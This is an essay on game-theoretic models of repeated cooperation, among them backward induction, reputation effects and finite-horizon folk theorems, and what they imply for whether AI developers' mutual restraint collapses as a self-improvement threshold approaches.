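# Why restraint in AI development may unravel as the self-improvement threshold approaches

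## Repeated cooperation and the problem of the last round, 1950 to 1981

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each person's result depends on what others choose. Much of it concerns rivals who would both gain by holding back, but who would each gain more by cheating while the other holds back. Such rivals will cheat if they meet only once. If they expect to keep meeting, they can hold back for years, because whoever cheats today can expect the other to retaliate tomorrow. But if both know which meeting will be their last, neither has a reason to hold back in it, because nobody can retaliate afterward. Rational rivals who see this will not hold back in any earlier meeting either, by a short chain of reasoning that dates back to around 1950.

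The companies and governments that develop AI compete with one another repeatedly. Restraint, which some people call pacing, means developing AI more slowly than one could, on condition that rivals do the same. Defection means speeding up, openly or in secret, while rivals hold back. A developer has reason to show restraint this year if it expects to face the same rivals next year, who can then respond to what it does now. But AI research may reach a self-improvement threshold, the point at which AI systems can speed up AI research enough for a lead to grow by itself. Before that point, laggards can catch up by copying and hiring. After it, the leader's systems would build their successors faster than anyone else's could, and the lead might become permanent, leaving rivals unable to catch up or resist. Whoever got there first would have no retaliation to fear. If rivals can see the threshold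 coming, does restraint fail only when they reach it, or in all the years before as well?

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the standard model of this conflict in early 1950 at the RAND Corporation, where mathematicians were studying military strategy. The mathematician Albert Tucker soon gave it a story in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each leniency for testifying against the other. The name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). In the abstract game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the table, higher numbers are better, and the first number in each cell goes to player A.

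| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, and the same holds for B, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this table, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player could gain by changing only their own choice. In a single round, only the order of the four numbers matters, but their sizes also matter once the players repeat the game. Nobody has measured such numbers for AI development, so the results below only illustrate a mechanism.

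When the same two players meet repeatedly with no fixed end, each round is called the stage game and the whole series is the repeated game. Each player weights the next round relative to the current one by a discount factor, $\delta$, between 0 and 1. At a discount factor of 0.8, ten points in the next round are worth eight now, and ten points two rounds away are worth 6.4. One simple strategy is grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until either player defects, then defects in every later round.

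Suppose B plays grim trigger and A considers cheating. What matters to A, besides the payoff in this round, is the continuation value, meaning what the rest of the game is worth from the next round on. If A cooperates, A collects 3 now and 3 in every later round. If A defects, A collects 5 now and 1 in every later round, because B will never cooperate again and A's best reply to permanent defection is to defect too. An endless stream of one point per round, starting next round, has a present worth of $\delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperation is therefore the better choice for A when

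$$3+\frac{3\delta}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ leaves $3 \ge 5-4\delta$, and so

$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{5-3}{5-1}=0.5.$$

The numerator is the gain from cheating once, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff for cheating and the payoff under punishment. A simpler calculation gives the same result. Cheating gains 2 points today and loses 2 points in every later round. At a discount factor of 0.5, those later losses are worth 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to 2, the same as the gain. A rational player would also carry out the threat behind grim trigger. Once somebody has defected, each player expects the other to defect for good, and the best response to that is to defect.

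The discount factor can reflect both a player's impatience and the player's doubt that the game will continue. If impatience gives the next round a weight of 0.95 and the game has a 90% chance of continuing, the next round counts for 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, well above the critical value. If the chance of continuing falls to 50%, the product is 0.475, just below the critical value, and grim trigger no longer sustains cooperation even though the player is as patient as before. Theorists call the influence of expected later rounds on present choices the shadow of the future, and both impatience and doubt weaken it.

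Restraint among AI developers can fail simply because they come to think their dealings may soon be over, even if they become no greedier or more reckless. The calculation assumes, however, that neither player causes the end and that neither gains or loses anything after it. A developer that crossed the self-improvement threshold would end those dealings itself and keep gaining afterwards, which would make cooperation much harder to sustain than if the end were accidental.

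The folk theorem describes how much cooperation repetition can support. It got its name because game theorists knew the result before anyone claimed it in print. Any pair of average payoffs can arise in an equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game if the players are patient enough, provided that some pattern of play could produce the pair and that each player gets more than the minimum to which the other can hold them. In the table above the minimum is 1, since a player can guarantee that much by defecting. Steady cooperation, which gives each player 3, qualifies. So does an arrangement in which B always cooperates and A defects in every third round. A then averages about 3.67 and B only 2, which B can accept because the alternative is 1.

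The theorem shows that cooperation is possible among patient rivals, not that it is likely. Permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium however patient they are. Rivals who want restraint must still settle on one of very many possible arrangements, and they may disagree about which one is fair.

### Working backward from round 10

All of this depends on there being no known last round. Suppose instead that the two players agree to play exactly ten rounds, without discounting, which wouldn't change the argument. Backward induction means solving the game from its last round to its first.

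Round 10 is the last, so neither player's choice can affect later play. The round is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and both players defect.

In round 9, each player would like to trade cooperation now for cooperation in round 10. But both know that both will defect in round 10, whatever happens now. Each can therefore count on 1 point from round 10 and must choose a move in round 9 based on that round's payoffs alone. A does better by defecting whatever B does. If B cooperates, A finishes the two rounds with 6 points by defecting and 4 by cooperating. If B defects, A finishes with 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating.

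In round 8 the players can count on 2 more points from the two rounds still to come. That adds 2 to every number in the table, so defecting earns a total of 7 rather than 5 if the rival cooperates, and 3 rather than 2 if the rival defects. Both defect again. The sum from later rounds grows by one point with each step back, but adding the same sum to every cell cannot change which choice is better. In round 1 that sum is 9, so defecting earns 14 rather than 12 if the rival cooperates, and 10 rather than 9 if the rival defects. The players defect in all ten rounds and finish with 10 points each, when steady cooperation would have given them 30 each.

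This collapse is called unraveling, because cooperation fails in every earlier round once the players know that it will fail in a later one. Suppose both players plan to cooperate in all 10 rounds, for 30 points each. A can get 32 by defecting only in round 10. B foresees this and plans to defect from round 9, A responds by planning to defect from round 8, and so on. At each step, the player who moves the first defection one round earlier gains 2 points over matching the rival's plan, and that gain is as large in round 2 as in round 10.

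The length of the game does not matter. Players who face a 90% chance of another round after each one will play ten rounds on average, and they can cooperate throughout because their discount factor of 0.9 is far above the critical 0.5. Players who know that they have exactly ten rounds, or exactly ten thousand, cannot cooperate if they reason in this way and each is certain that the other does.

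David Hume had described the two-move version in the eighteenth century, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reprints. One farmer's corn ripens today and his neighbor's tomorrow, and each needs the other's help. The first farmer will have no reason to return the favor once his own harvest is in. His neighbor foresees this and stays home, and both lose their crops. The theorists of the 1950s added that a longer series of harvests does not help if the farmers know when it will end.

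### One hundred rounds at RAND

In January 1950, before the game had its name, Flood and Dresher tried it on two colleagues, Armen Alchian, an economist at UCLA, and John D. Williams, a mathematician at RAND. They wanted to know whether people would settle into a Nash equilibrium even when doing so would earn them less than cooperating. Alchian and Williams played one hundred rounds and communicated only through their moves. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) gives the payoffs, which were in cents and favored Williams. Alchian's come first in each cell.

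| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alchian defects** | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

If both men had defected in all hundred rounds, Alchian would have earned nothing and Williams 50 cents. If both had always cooperated, Alchian would have earned 50 cents and Williams a dollar. They actually earned 40 cents and 65 cents. These totals imply that both cooperated in exactly 60 rounds, and that Alchian was the only defector in ten more rounds than Williams was.

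The notes both men kept as they played explain the difference. According to *Fairness vs Goodness*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Williams saw the chance to cooperate at once, while Alchian took longer. Even after Alchian began cooperating, he defected now and then because he thought it fair for the two to finish with similar totals. Williams punished him each time. "He's crazy. I'll teach him the hard way," Williams wrote. Alchian wrote of Williams, "He won't share. He'll punish me for trying!" Most of the defection in this record seems to have come from a dispute over how to divide the gains, which the folk theorem leaves room for, and little of it from the approaching end of the game.

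What happened in the last few rounds is less certain. The economist Barkley Rosser, whose account Econlib (2013) reprinted, says that cooperation broke down just before the end, "as expected". A reader commenting under the LessWrong essay reports more specifically that Alchian defected in the next-to-last round and Williams still cooperated in the last. Both reports are second-hand. Truth on the Market's *Armen Alchian Plays Prisoners Dilemma* (2008) notes that William Poundstone's 1992 book includes the players' own round-by-round comments. Even if the second-hand reports are right, any unraveling reached back only one or two rounds out of a hundred. This was also a single session between two clever men playing for pennies, so it is very weak evidence by itself.

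Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence that the Nash equilibrium does not describe how people play. They preferred a principle of splitting the difference, which Flood proposed as an addition to the usual theory in *Some Experimental Games* (1958). John Nash read a draft of their report and disagreed. They printed his comment in the report but did not change their minds.

Nash's comment is about ten sentences long and contains much of the later theory. He objected that Flood and Dresher had observed one large game with a hundred moves, not a hundred separate games. In the large game, a strategy is a complete plan that includes reactions to the other player. Nash agreed that permanent defection is still the only true equilibrium of that game, but he said that two players using the strategy now called grim trigger would be "very nearly at equilibrium". The payoffs support this. Against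 a grim-trigger opponent, the most Alchian could have gained by deviating was half a cent on top of 50 cents, by defecting in round 100. Williams could have gained one cent on top of a dollar. Nash added that grim trigger would be a true equilibrium if the game had no fixed stopping point or if the payoffs earned interest.

Nash also doubted that anyone could carry the backward reasoning through a hundred rounds. He predicted that people would play roughly as if the game had no definite end, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end" and a few tests of the opponent's mettle along the way. He was surprised by how much money the two players had failed to collect. His reading fits the record better than Flood and Dresher's because it explains both the long run of cooperation and the trouble near the end. For anyone applying the theory to AI, it leaves open the awkward question of whether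 players who ignore a distant end because the reasoning is too long for them will stop ignoring it as the end nears and the reasoning gets shorter.

Howard Raiffa ran his own informal experiments at about the same time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his subjects did not behave as backward induction predicts, whether or not he had taught them some theory. In *Games and Decisions* (1957), the textbook that put the name "prisoner's dilemma" into print, R. Duncan Luce and Raiffa therefore treated the induction as a puzzle about rationality and conjectured that reasonable people will cooperate if they play the game repeatedly. Early laboratory results were mixed. *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Lave, 1960) discussed experiments with so little cooperation that the conjecture looked unsubstantiated, as well as techniques that had produced much more.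 Lave attributed the gap to differences in method between economists and psychologists. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) still described the data as seemingly contradictory, but they found that people cooperate early on and learn to defect sooner as they gain experience.

### Twenty towns and a centipede

Restraint among rivals depends on both threats and promises, and the German economist Reinhard Selten found that backward induction undermines threats too. In *The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978), a chain store has branches in twenty towns and faces one possible competitor in each. The competitors decide publicly, one after another, whether to open a rival shop. If one does, the chain can accept it or start a price war.

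| In each town | Competitor gets | Chain gets |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Competitor enters, chain accepts it | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, chain starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

Reasoning backward from town 20 undermines the chain's obvious policy, which is to fight the first few entrants and take the losses in order to frighten off the others. In town 20, no competitor remains to be frightened, so the chain would lose 2 points in a price war and gain nothing. It will accept the entrant, and the twentieth competitor, knowing this, will enter. A price war in town 19 could help the chain only by keeping the twentieth competitor out, which it cannot do, so the chain accepts that entrant as well. The same reasoning runs back to town 1. All twenty competitors enter and are accepted, and the chain ends with 40 points, compared with the 100 it would have earned if it could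 have made a believable threat from the start.

Hardly anyone believes that a real chain store would accept every entrant. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) shows how fighting could be more profitable. The chain could fight the first seven entrants and earn nothing from them. If the next nine competitors then stayed out, it would have 45 points, already more than the 40 it gets by accepting everybody. Under Selten's assumptions they will not stay out, because everyone knows the chain's payoffs and knows that it is rational, so they learn nothing new about it from seven price wars. The eighth competitor should therefore ignore those wars, though a real shopkeeper would be unlikely to do so.

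Selten saw no error in the logic. The working-paper version, *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974), describes a "disturbing disagreement" between the theory and plausible behavior, links it to the known problem with finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and concludes that explaining human conduct would require a theory of limited rationality. His game fits AI better than the prisoner's dilemma in one respect. In the table with 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who punishes a cheat loses nothing beyond the cooperation itself. A government or company that answered a rival's speed-up with sanctions, or with a dangerous speed-up of its own, would also harm itself, as the chain loses money in its price wars. The rival would ask whether the punisher would still accept that harm when there was little future left to protect.

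Robert Rosenthal of Bell Laboratories reduced the problem to a series of choices that later became known as the centipede game. Two players take turns either stopping the game or letting it continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple version that starts with five $1 bills on a table. On each turn, a player may take one bill, which passes the turn, or two bills, which ends the game and leaves the rest unclaimed.

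If both players take one bill at every turn, the first player ends up with three dollars and the second with two. But on the fourth turn, when two bills remain, the second player would take both, because she then finishes with three dollars instead of two. That would leave the first player with two dollars, so he would take two bills on the third turn and finish with three. She foresees this and would take two on the second turn, and he foresees that on the first. He therefore takes two dollars at once, she gets nothing, and three dollars stay on the table.

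Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, argued that a sensible player should not reason like this, because one can never be sure what another person will do. He had asked acquaintances to choose between taking a guaranteed sum and letting a stranger decide the outcome. The stranger could either give them a million dollars and receive one dollar, or leave everyone with nothing. A sensible stranger would take the dollar, but everyone he asked was willing to accept a guaranteed sum of less than a million instead.

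Rosenthal reasoned that if people doubt others this much in so plain a case, they should treat the other player's moves like chance events and assign them probabilities. In his example, a player is more likely to pick the better of two options the more there is to gain by it. At the last move of the game, stopping is better by one unit, and the player continues with a probability of only 0.1. One move earlier, the other player compares 8 units for stopping with an expected 7.3 for continuing, a smaller difference, and continues with a probability of 0.22. At the move before that, the comparison is 9 against about 8.7, and the probability of continuing is about 0.36. The probability keeps rising toward the start of the game and reaches 1 before the calculation gets back to the first move. Rosenthal granted that readers might find it difficult to believe in his specific formula and in the assumption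 that it is common knowledge between the players. His example still shows that the induction breaks easily, because the same step-by-step method that produces complete defection under perfect certainty can produce cooperation at the start when the players are only fairly sure of each other.

### What the induction needs

By 1981, theorists had a valid argument whose conclusion few of them would have acted on. Whether restraint in AI development must unravel depends on how many of the argument's four premises hold for AI.

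Both players must know when the game ends, and this must be common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. A shopkeeper and his customer can be certain that they will do business fewer than a trillion times, but neither knows which transaction will be the last, so the reasoning has no place to start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Becker and Cudd with an exception. No fixed last round is needed if the players know how the chance of continuing changes from round to round. Once that chance drops and stays so low that future punishment no longer outweighs the gain from cheating, that round serves as the last one and the induction begins there. A self-improvement threshold with no known date could work like this if developers' estimates of how near it is rose together. But each developer would have to calculate the same effective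 last round and be sure that the other had done so too. Two developers who expect the threshold in different years, or who keep their estimates to themselves, do not meet this condition.

The stage game must also have only one equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, rational players will both defect in round 10 whatever happened before, so conduct in round 9 cannot be rewarded or punished. If the game had two equilibria, one better than the other, the players could make the better one in round 10 depend on good behavior in round 9. The stag hunt is such a game. Two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together, a hunter who goes after hare gets 3 regardless, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0. Each prefers to cooperate if the other does. If AI developers fear the technology enough to want to hold back as long as everyone else does, they are in a stag hunt, and a last round does not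 by itself give them a reason to defect. They still need to trust each other, but that is a different and probably easier problem.

The argument for defection also assumes common knowledge of rationality. Both players must be rational, and in a ten-round game A must also be certain that B is certain, through many layers, that nobody will ever make an irrational move. They must keep believing this even when the evidence contradicts it. After nine rounds of unbroken cooperation, each is supposed to expect defection in the tenth from a rival who has never defected, although according to the theory that rival should have defected in all nine. Small doubts at any layer can make it worthwhile to cooperate for a while, as Rosenthal's numbers suggest and as other economists proved soon afterwards. Governments and companies surely have such doubts about each other, though it is less clear that their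 doubts encourage cooperation.

Finally, the players must have no way to change later payoffs, so the payoffs in round 10 are the same whatever anyone did in rounds 1 to 9. If the players could sign an enforceable contract in round 3, or give a third party a deposit that a cheater would forfeit, round 10 would be a different game and the induction would have to restart from its new outcome. AI developers can change their later payoffs. They can build the means of checking on one another while they still have time. But a developer can also cheat quietly in round 6, enter round 10 with a larger lead, and make the last round come sooner than its rivals expected.

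## How cooperation can survive a known end, 1980 to 1999

The induction from the last round leads to complete defection only if its premises hold exactly. From 1980 on, economists relaxed the premises one at a time, sometimes only slightly, and found that rational players could cooperate through most of a long game even though everyone knew it would end. But cooperation survives for a different reason in each case, and in some cases it fails when a player can gain a great deal by cheating.

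### A rival who might return every favor

Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 for a fixed number of rounds. B is 99% sure that A is selfish, but allows a 1% chance that A plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved that a small doubt like this limits the number of rounds in which either player defects, and that the limit is the same however long the game is.

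With 100 rounds left, B can play grim trigger. Compared with mutual defection, B gains 2 points a round, or 200 in all, if A plays tit-for-tat, and loses at most 1 point in total if A is selfish. A 1% chance that A plays tit-for-tat is therefore worth 2 points to B, which is more than B could lose.

If A is selfish, it can profit from B's hope that A plays tit-for-tat, but only by hiding its selfishness. Defecting against a cooperating B would immediately gain A 2 points. But a tit-for-tat player never defects first, so the defection would reveal that A is selfish, and both players would then defect until the end, as in the ordinary finite game. While enough rounds remain, A does better by copying tit-for-tat. B may well suspect the pretense but has no reason to expose it, because B earns 3 points a round whether or not A's cooperation is sincere.

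The last phase of such a game is too complicated to write down easily, so Kreps and colleagues worked out bounds instead. Set the payoff for mutual defection at 0 and for mutual cooperation at 1. Write $a$ for the payoff of a lone defector, $b$ for that of a lone cooperator, and $q$ for the probability that B gives to tit-for-tat. A selfish A is then certain to copy tit-for-tat while the number of remaining rounds is greater than

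$$\frac{2a-4b+2q}{q}.$$

On this scale the payoffs 5 and 0 become $a=2$ and $b=-0.5$, and the formula gives 62 rounds for a doubt of 10% and 602 rounds for a doubt of 1%. The formula does not depend on the length of the game, because A only compares the gain from one defection now with the value of the remaining rounds.

B has little reason to defect before that point either. While A copies B's moves, a single defection earns B 5 points, then 0 in the next round, when B cooperates to restore A's cooperation. Two rounds of cooperation would have earned 6. B can guarantee nearly 3 points a round by cooperating, so B will not accept many such losses. With a doubt of 10%, somebody defects in at most about 330 rounds, whether the game lasts a thousand rounds or a million. Even this limit overstates the problem. Kreps and colleagues mention a case in which B is certain to be facing tit-for-tat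 and should defect only in the final round, yet their formula allows for ten rounds with a defection.

Cooperation can survive even when B knows that A is selfish, as long as A is not sure that B knows. A will still copy tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving B, and B will act deceived because doing so benefits B. The same happens if A knows that B knows, but B is unsure whether A knows this, and so on through any number of layers. Cooperation requires only that A's selfishness is not common knowledge. This condition is easier to meet than it looks, because two governments that distrust each other completely may still be unsure what the other side believes about them.

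Whether doubt about a rival sustains cooperation depends on what the doubt is, though. Kreps and colleagues also considered a rival who might prefer mutual cooperation to cheating, as the hunters do in a stag hunt. If only one player could be like this, both defect throughout. If each suspects the other might be, they may cooperate until the last few rounds or fail to, depending on what each expects. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin generalized the reputation result in 1986, showing that for any outcome the folk theorem allows, good or bad, some small doubt will support it (Benoît and Krishna 1998, *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*). A developer has a reason to hold back if it suspects its rival will match restraint with restraint, but not if it suspects its rival will race whatever happens.

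### A worse outcome to threaten with

Cooperation can survive a known end even without doubts between the players when the stage game has more than one equilibrium. In *Finitely Repeated Games*, Benoît and Krishna (1985) studied such games with perfectly rational and perfectly informed players. A two-round game without discounting illustrates their theorem. Both players have a third action, fighting, which harms everyone.

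| | B cooperates | B defects | B fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −3, −3 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| **A fights** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | −2, −2 |

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. So is mutual fighting, because a player who stops alone gets −3 instead of −2. The players can now plan to cooperate in round 1. If both do, they defect in round 2 and get 1 each. If either cheats, they both fight in round 2 and get −2 each. A player who cheats in round 1 gets 5 points instead of 3, but then gets −2 instead of 1 in round 2, and so finishes with 3 points instead of 4. The threat to fight is credible because neither player gains by stopping alone.

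The plan works even though nobody cooperates in round 2. In a ten-round game, the players could cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, earning 28 points each instead of the 10 they would get under the original induction. Benoît and Krishna proved that if the game is long enough, the players' average payoffs can come arbitrarily close to any that the folk theorem permits in an endless game, without anyone having to make an irrational threat.

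Their theorem requires that every player do better in one equilibrium of the stage game than in another. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, showed that a weaker condition is both necessary and sufficient. At least one player must do better in one equilibrium than in another. The threat of the worse equilibrium can then make that player reward or punish a second player, the two of them can do the same to a third, and so on until everyone has something to lose.

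The two economists also saw a weakness in their argument. Suppose A cheats in round 1. The punishment would give each player −2 in round 2, but both would prefer to forget the matter and take 1 each, and nothing stops them from agreeing to that. If A expects this agreement, the threat no longer deters cheating. In *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, Benoît and Krishna (1993) worked out which results survive when players can always renegotiate. In a very long game, the surviving payoffs are either a single pair or a connected range of efficient pairs, in which neither player could do better without the other doing worse. In the example above, only constant defection survives. Cooperation would be sturdier if the last round had one equilibrium that favored A and another that favored B, because the injured player would then gain from the punishment and refuse to call it off. Sanctions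 that cost both sides money are open to the objection that both would rather call them off, as is speeding up dangerously because a rival has.

### Small gains and short memories

John Nash had called grim trigger "very nearly" an equilibrium of the hundred-round game at RAND. Roy Radner made that idea exact in 1980. In his epsilon-equilibrium, no player can raise their average payoff per round by more than a small amount, epsilon, by switching strategies. In ten rounds of the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player's best response to grim trigger is to defect only in round 10, which earns 2 extra points, or 0.2 per round. If both players ignore gains below 0.25 per round, they can cooperate in all ten rounds, including the last. Over a thousand rounds, the same 2 points come to only 0.002 per round, so even players with a much smaller epsilon could cooperate throughout.

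In their 1998 survey, Benoît and Krishna explain why this is not fully convincing. A small average can hide a large sum, since a player who ignores 0.01 points per round ignores 1,000 points over 100,000 rounds. Chou and Geanakoplos avoided this problem in 1988 by limiting the total a player will forgo. But a total that is small compared with the whole game may be large compared with the rounds that remain. At round 10, A is choosing between 3 points and 5, and it is hard to see why A should still compare the difference with the 27 points already earned.

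Chou and Geanakoplos also found that any tolerance, however small, is enough in games where players choose how much to cooperate and payoffs change smoothly with that choice. In the last round, each player holds back slightly more than self-interest requires, because the gain from not doing so is too small to matter. The players can withhold this extra restraint from a cheat, so each has a little to lose by cheating in the round before. They can therefore hold back a bit more in that round, which adds to what a cheat would lose in earlier rounds. Cooperation builds up backward from the last round, just as it unravels in the prisoner's dilemma. The pace of AI development is also a matter of degree, but its payoffs may not be smooth. If a small extra effort carries a developer over the self-improvement threshold, a small act of cheating could bring a very large gain.

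Abraham Neyman kept strict maximization and limited the players' memories instead. He treated each strategy as an automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies one action, and the rival's action determines which state comes next. Grim trigger needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting ever after. To cooperate for 99 rounds against a cooperating rival and defect in the hundredth, a machine needs at least 100 states. With fewer, it must return to an earlier state by round 100, and because all its earlier states make it cooperate, it cooperates in round 100 too. A player with such a machine would gain by defecting in the last round but cannot count the rounds well enough to do it.

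Surprisingly, much larger memories do not destroy cooperation. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* restates his 1985 theorem. For any whole number $k$, if the number of rounds $T$ is large enough and each player has between $T^{1/k}$ and $T^k$ states, some equilibrium gives each player a payoff within $1/k$ of the cooperative payoff. With $k=3$, players in a 1,000-round game could have anywhere from ten states to a billion, provided that 1,000 rounds are enough for the theorem to apply. Players with a billion states can count to 1,000, but, roughly speaking, the equilibrium has them follow long, randomly chosen patterns of moves that take up so much memory that too little is left to count the rounds as well.

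Neyman (1998), in *Finitely repeated games with finite automata*, stresses that these players strictly maximize their payoffs and know everything about the game. Cooperation vanishes if their memories grow exponentially with the game's length. For 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a machine with a separate state for every possible history of its rival's moves would need about $10^{30}$ states, so that limit is remote in a long game, though close in a short one. Companies and governments that expect five or ten more rounds before the self-improvement threshold can easily count them, so Neyman's theorem gives no reason to expect them to cooperate.

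### An end date that is not common knowledge

Two players can each know that their game will end soon and still have no agreed round from which to reason backward. *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end*, a 2012 article, describes a simple case. Each player receives a number. One of the two numbers is the true number of rounds, and the other is lower by five. A player who receives 15 knows that the game will last either 15 rounds, if the rival received 10, or 20 rounds, if the rival received 20. But a rival with 20 would have to allow for 25 rounds, and for the possibility that a player with 25 is allowing for 30. Each player knows that the game is finite and that the other knows it, but there is no round by which both commonly know the game will be over. Constant defection and cooperation until the next-to-last round are both equilibrium outcomes in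 this game.

Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in repeated games*, showed that cooperation can survive with only a very small gap in shared knowledge about when the game ends. His players always know the number of rounds, $T$, to within a fixed margin, and $T$ is extremely unlikely to be far from its expected value. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small, they know $T$ exactly, and each knows that the other knows it, and so on through about $\varepsilon T$ layers. If $\varepsilon$ is 1% and the game has 1,000 rounds, that makes ten layers. The players can still come close to any outcome that gives each of them more than their minimum. No two governments have ten layers of exact knowledge about each other's plans, so real rivals are much further from common knowledge than the theorem requires.

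*Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi 2024) offers a simpler example than Neyman's abstract construction. Two partners each decide every day whether to work or shirk. A partner who works loses 2 points and gives the other 4. Each knows only her own leaving date, and the partnership ends when the first of them leaves. A partner who will leave after tomorrow still works today, because the other will probably stay longer, does not know that tomorrow is the last day, and will work tomorrow if her partner works today. If the leaving dates are independent and the partnership always has at least a 50% chance of continuing to the next day, both partners can work until the last day, when the one who is leaving shirks. The 50% threshold would be the same if neither knew her own date.

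This simple arrangement breaks down when the two dates are closely linked. If tomorrow is my last day and probably yours too, you will probably shirk tomorrow whatever I do today, so the induction applies again. In the example, the arrangement fails once the chance that both partners have the same date exceeds one third. Salmi proved that cooperation can still last through most of a long partnership, as long as the link between the dates is less than certain. But as their dates approach, the partners have to choose at random between working and shirking, with probabilities that keep each other just willing to go on, and real partners may not manage that.

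The dates when AI developers expect to reach the self-improvement threshold are probably closely linked, because developers watch the same measurements of progress and hire from the same small group of researchers. A company that comes to expect the threshold next year therefore has good reason to think that its rivals do too. Salmi suggests that an organization facing a breakup may do better to tell its members privately than to announce it, because a public announcement makes the date common knowledge. Widely accepted forecasts of the threshold could undermine cooperation in the same way.

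### Do rational players have to follow the induction?

In the late 1980s, several philosophers and economists began to argue that the induction may fail even between players who start out fully confident in each other's rationality. In the version with five $1 bills, the first player should, in theory, take two bills at once and end the game. Suppose he takes only one. The second player can now take two and finish with $2. She can also take one, which leaves her with $3 if he takes one again and $1 if he takes two. The gamble is worth taking if she thinks there is at least an even chance that he will take one again. In theory he never would, but his first move already contradicted the theory, so she may doubt that it predicts his next one.

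Pettit and Sugden (1989) argued on such grounds in *The Backward Induction Paradox* that players are not entitled to assume that they will go on believing in each other's rationality whatever happens. The induction needs this assumption because it works out what would follow from moves that no rational player is supposed to make. If the first player's odd opening would make the second player take one bill, he could take two on his next turn and finish with $3 instead of $2. The opening would then be rational, and she could not tell from it whether he is foolish or clever. Ken Binmore had raised a similar objection in 1987. He later restated it in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, arguing that rational players would not necessarily keep following the induction once somebody had departed from it.

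Robert Aumann replied with a proof in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that if the players' rationality is common knowledge, the game ends as backward induction predicts. His theorem covers games in which the players move one at a time and see every move, such as the game with the bills. For that game, Aumann's *On the Centipede Game* (1998) assumes only that players choose rationally at points they actually reach. Reasoning backward from the fourth turn then shows that play never gets past the first. Under this assumption no surprising move occurs, so no player has to interpret one.

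Robert Stalnaker then proved that common knowledge of rationality does not lead to the induction's outcome. According to Halpern's *Substantive rationality and backward induction* (2016), Aumann and Stalnaker were both right, but they meant different things by saying that a player would act rationally if play reached a certain point. Aumann asks what the player would do there given everyone's current beliefs. Stalnaker lets the player's beliefs about the rival change along the way, as Pettit and Sugden also wanted. Some defenders of the induction have tried to rely on weaker assumptions. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999), for example, rebuilds the case for constant defection by assuming only that the players do not positively expect to be irrational later. Binmore eventually conceded, in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011), that Aumann's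 claim can be justified under a suitable interpretation of knowledge.

Aumann's theorem is hard to fault logically, but it concerns players whose confidence in each other's rationality is never tested by contrary evidence. Real rivals revise their opinions. A company that has watched a competitor hold back for three years, when in theory it should have raced from the start, has learned something about that competitor, perhaps that it can be trusted, or perhaps only that it is patient and waiting for a better moment to cheat.

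### When the gain from cheating is very large

In their survey, Benoît and Krishna fit most of these results into one framework. The players go through a long game followed by a short end-game, and they can cooperate in the long game if cheating would bring a large enough loss in the end-game. Doubts about the rival, a second equilibrium and a tolerance for small losses can each create the threat of such a loss. The loss has to be larger than what a player could gain by cheating just before the end-game starts, so all three become less reliable as that gain grows.

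Radner's result would not hold near the self-improvement threshold, because it depends on players ignoring small gains, and nobody would ignore a permanent lead over all rivals. Neyman's result does not require the gains to be small, because his players' limited memories keep them from counting the rounds however much they would gain from it. But he treats the size of their memories as fixed, and a company that expected an enormous reward for acting in the right month would spend whatever it took to find out which month that was.

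The threat of a worse equilibrium can grow, but only slowly. In the two-round example, cheating costs 3 points in the last round, so the plan collapses if a lone defector gets more than 6. The players can add closing rounds in which to fight, but each adds only 3 points to the threat, so deterring someone who would gain 300 points by cheating would take 100 such rounds. The threat also works only if fighting remains an equilibrium, which it would not if one side could win a decisive advantage by racing ahead while the other was busy retaliating.

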